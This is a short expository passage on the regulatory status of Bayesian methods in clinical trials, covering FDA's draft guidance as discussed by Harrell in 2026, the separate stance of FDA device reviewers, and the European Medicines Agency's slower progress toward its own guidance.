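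FDA's Bayesian guidance was still a draft in May 2026, when Harrell discussed it in a talk, *Implications of the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance* (2026). He welcomed it as the first time FDA had put forward purely Bayesian measures of a trial's performance. The guidance doesn't apply to medical devices, which a separate part of FDA reviews. Wilson and Mortillo write in *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials* that the device reviewers have recently seemed more comfortable with Bayesian designs that control the false positive rate. The European Medicines Agency has published only a concept paper and expects to issue a fuller paper in 2028. Until then, a company that wants to sell the same drug in the United States and Europe can't be sure that a trial without calibration will satisfy both regulators.
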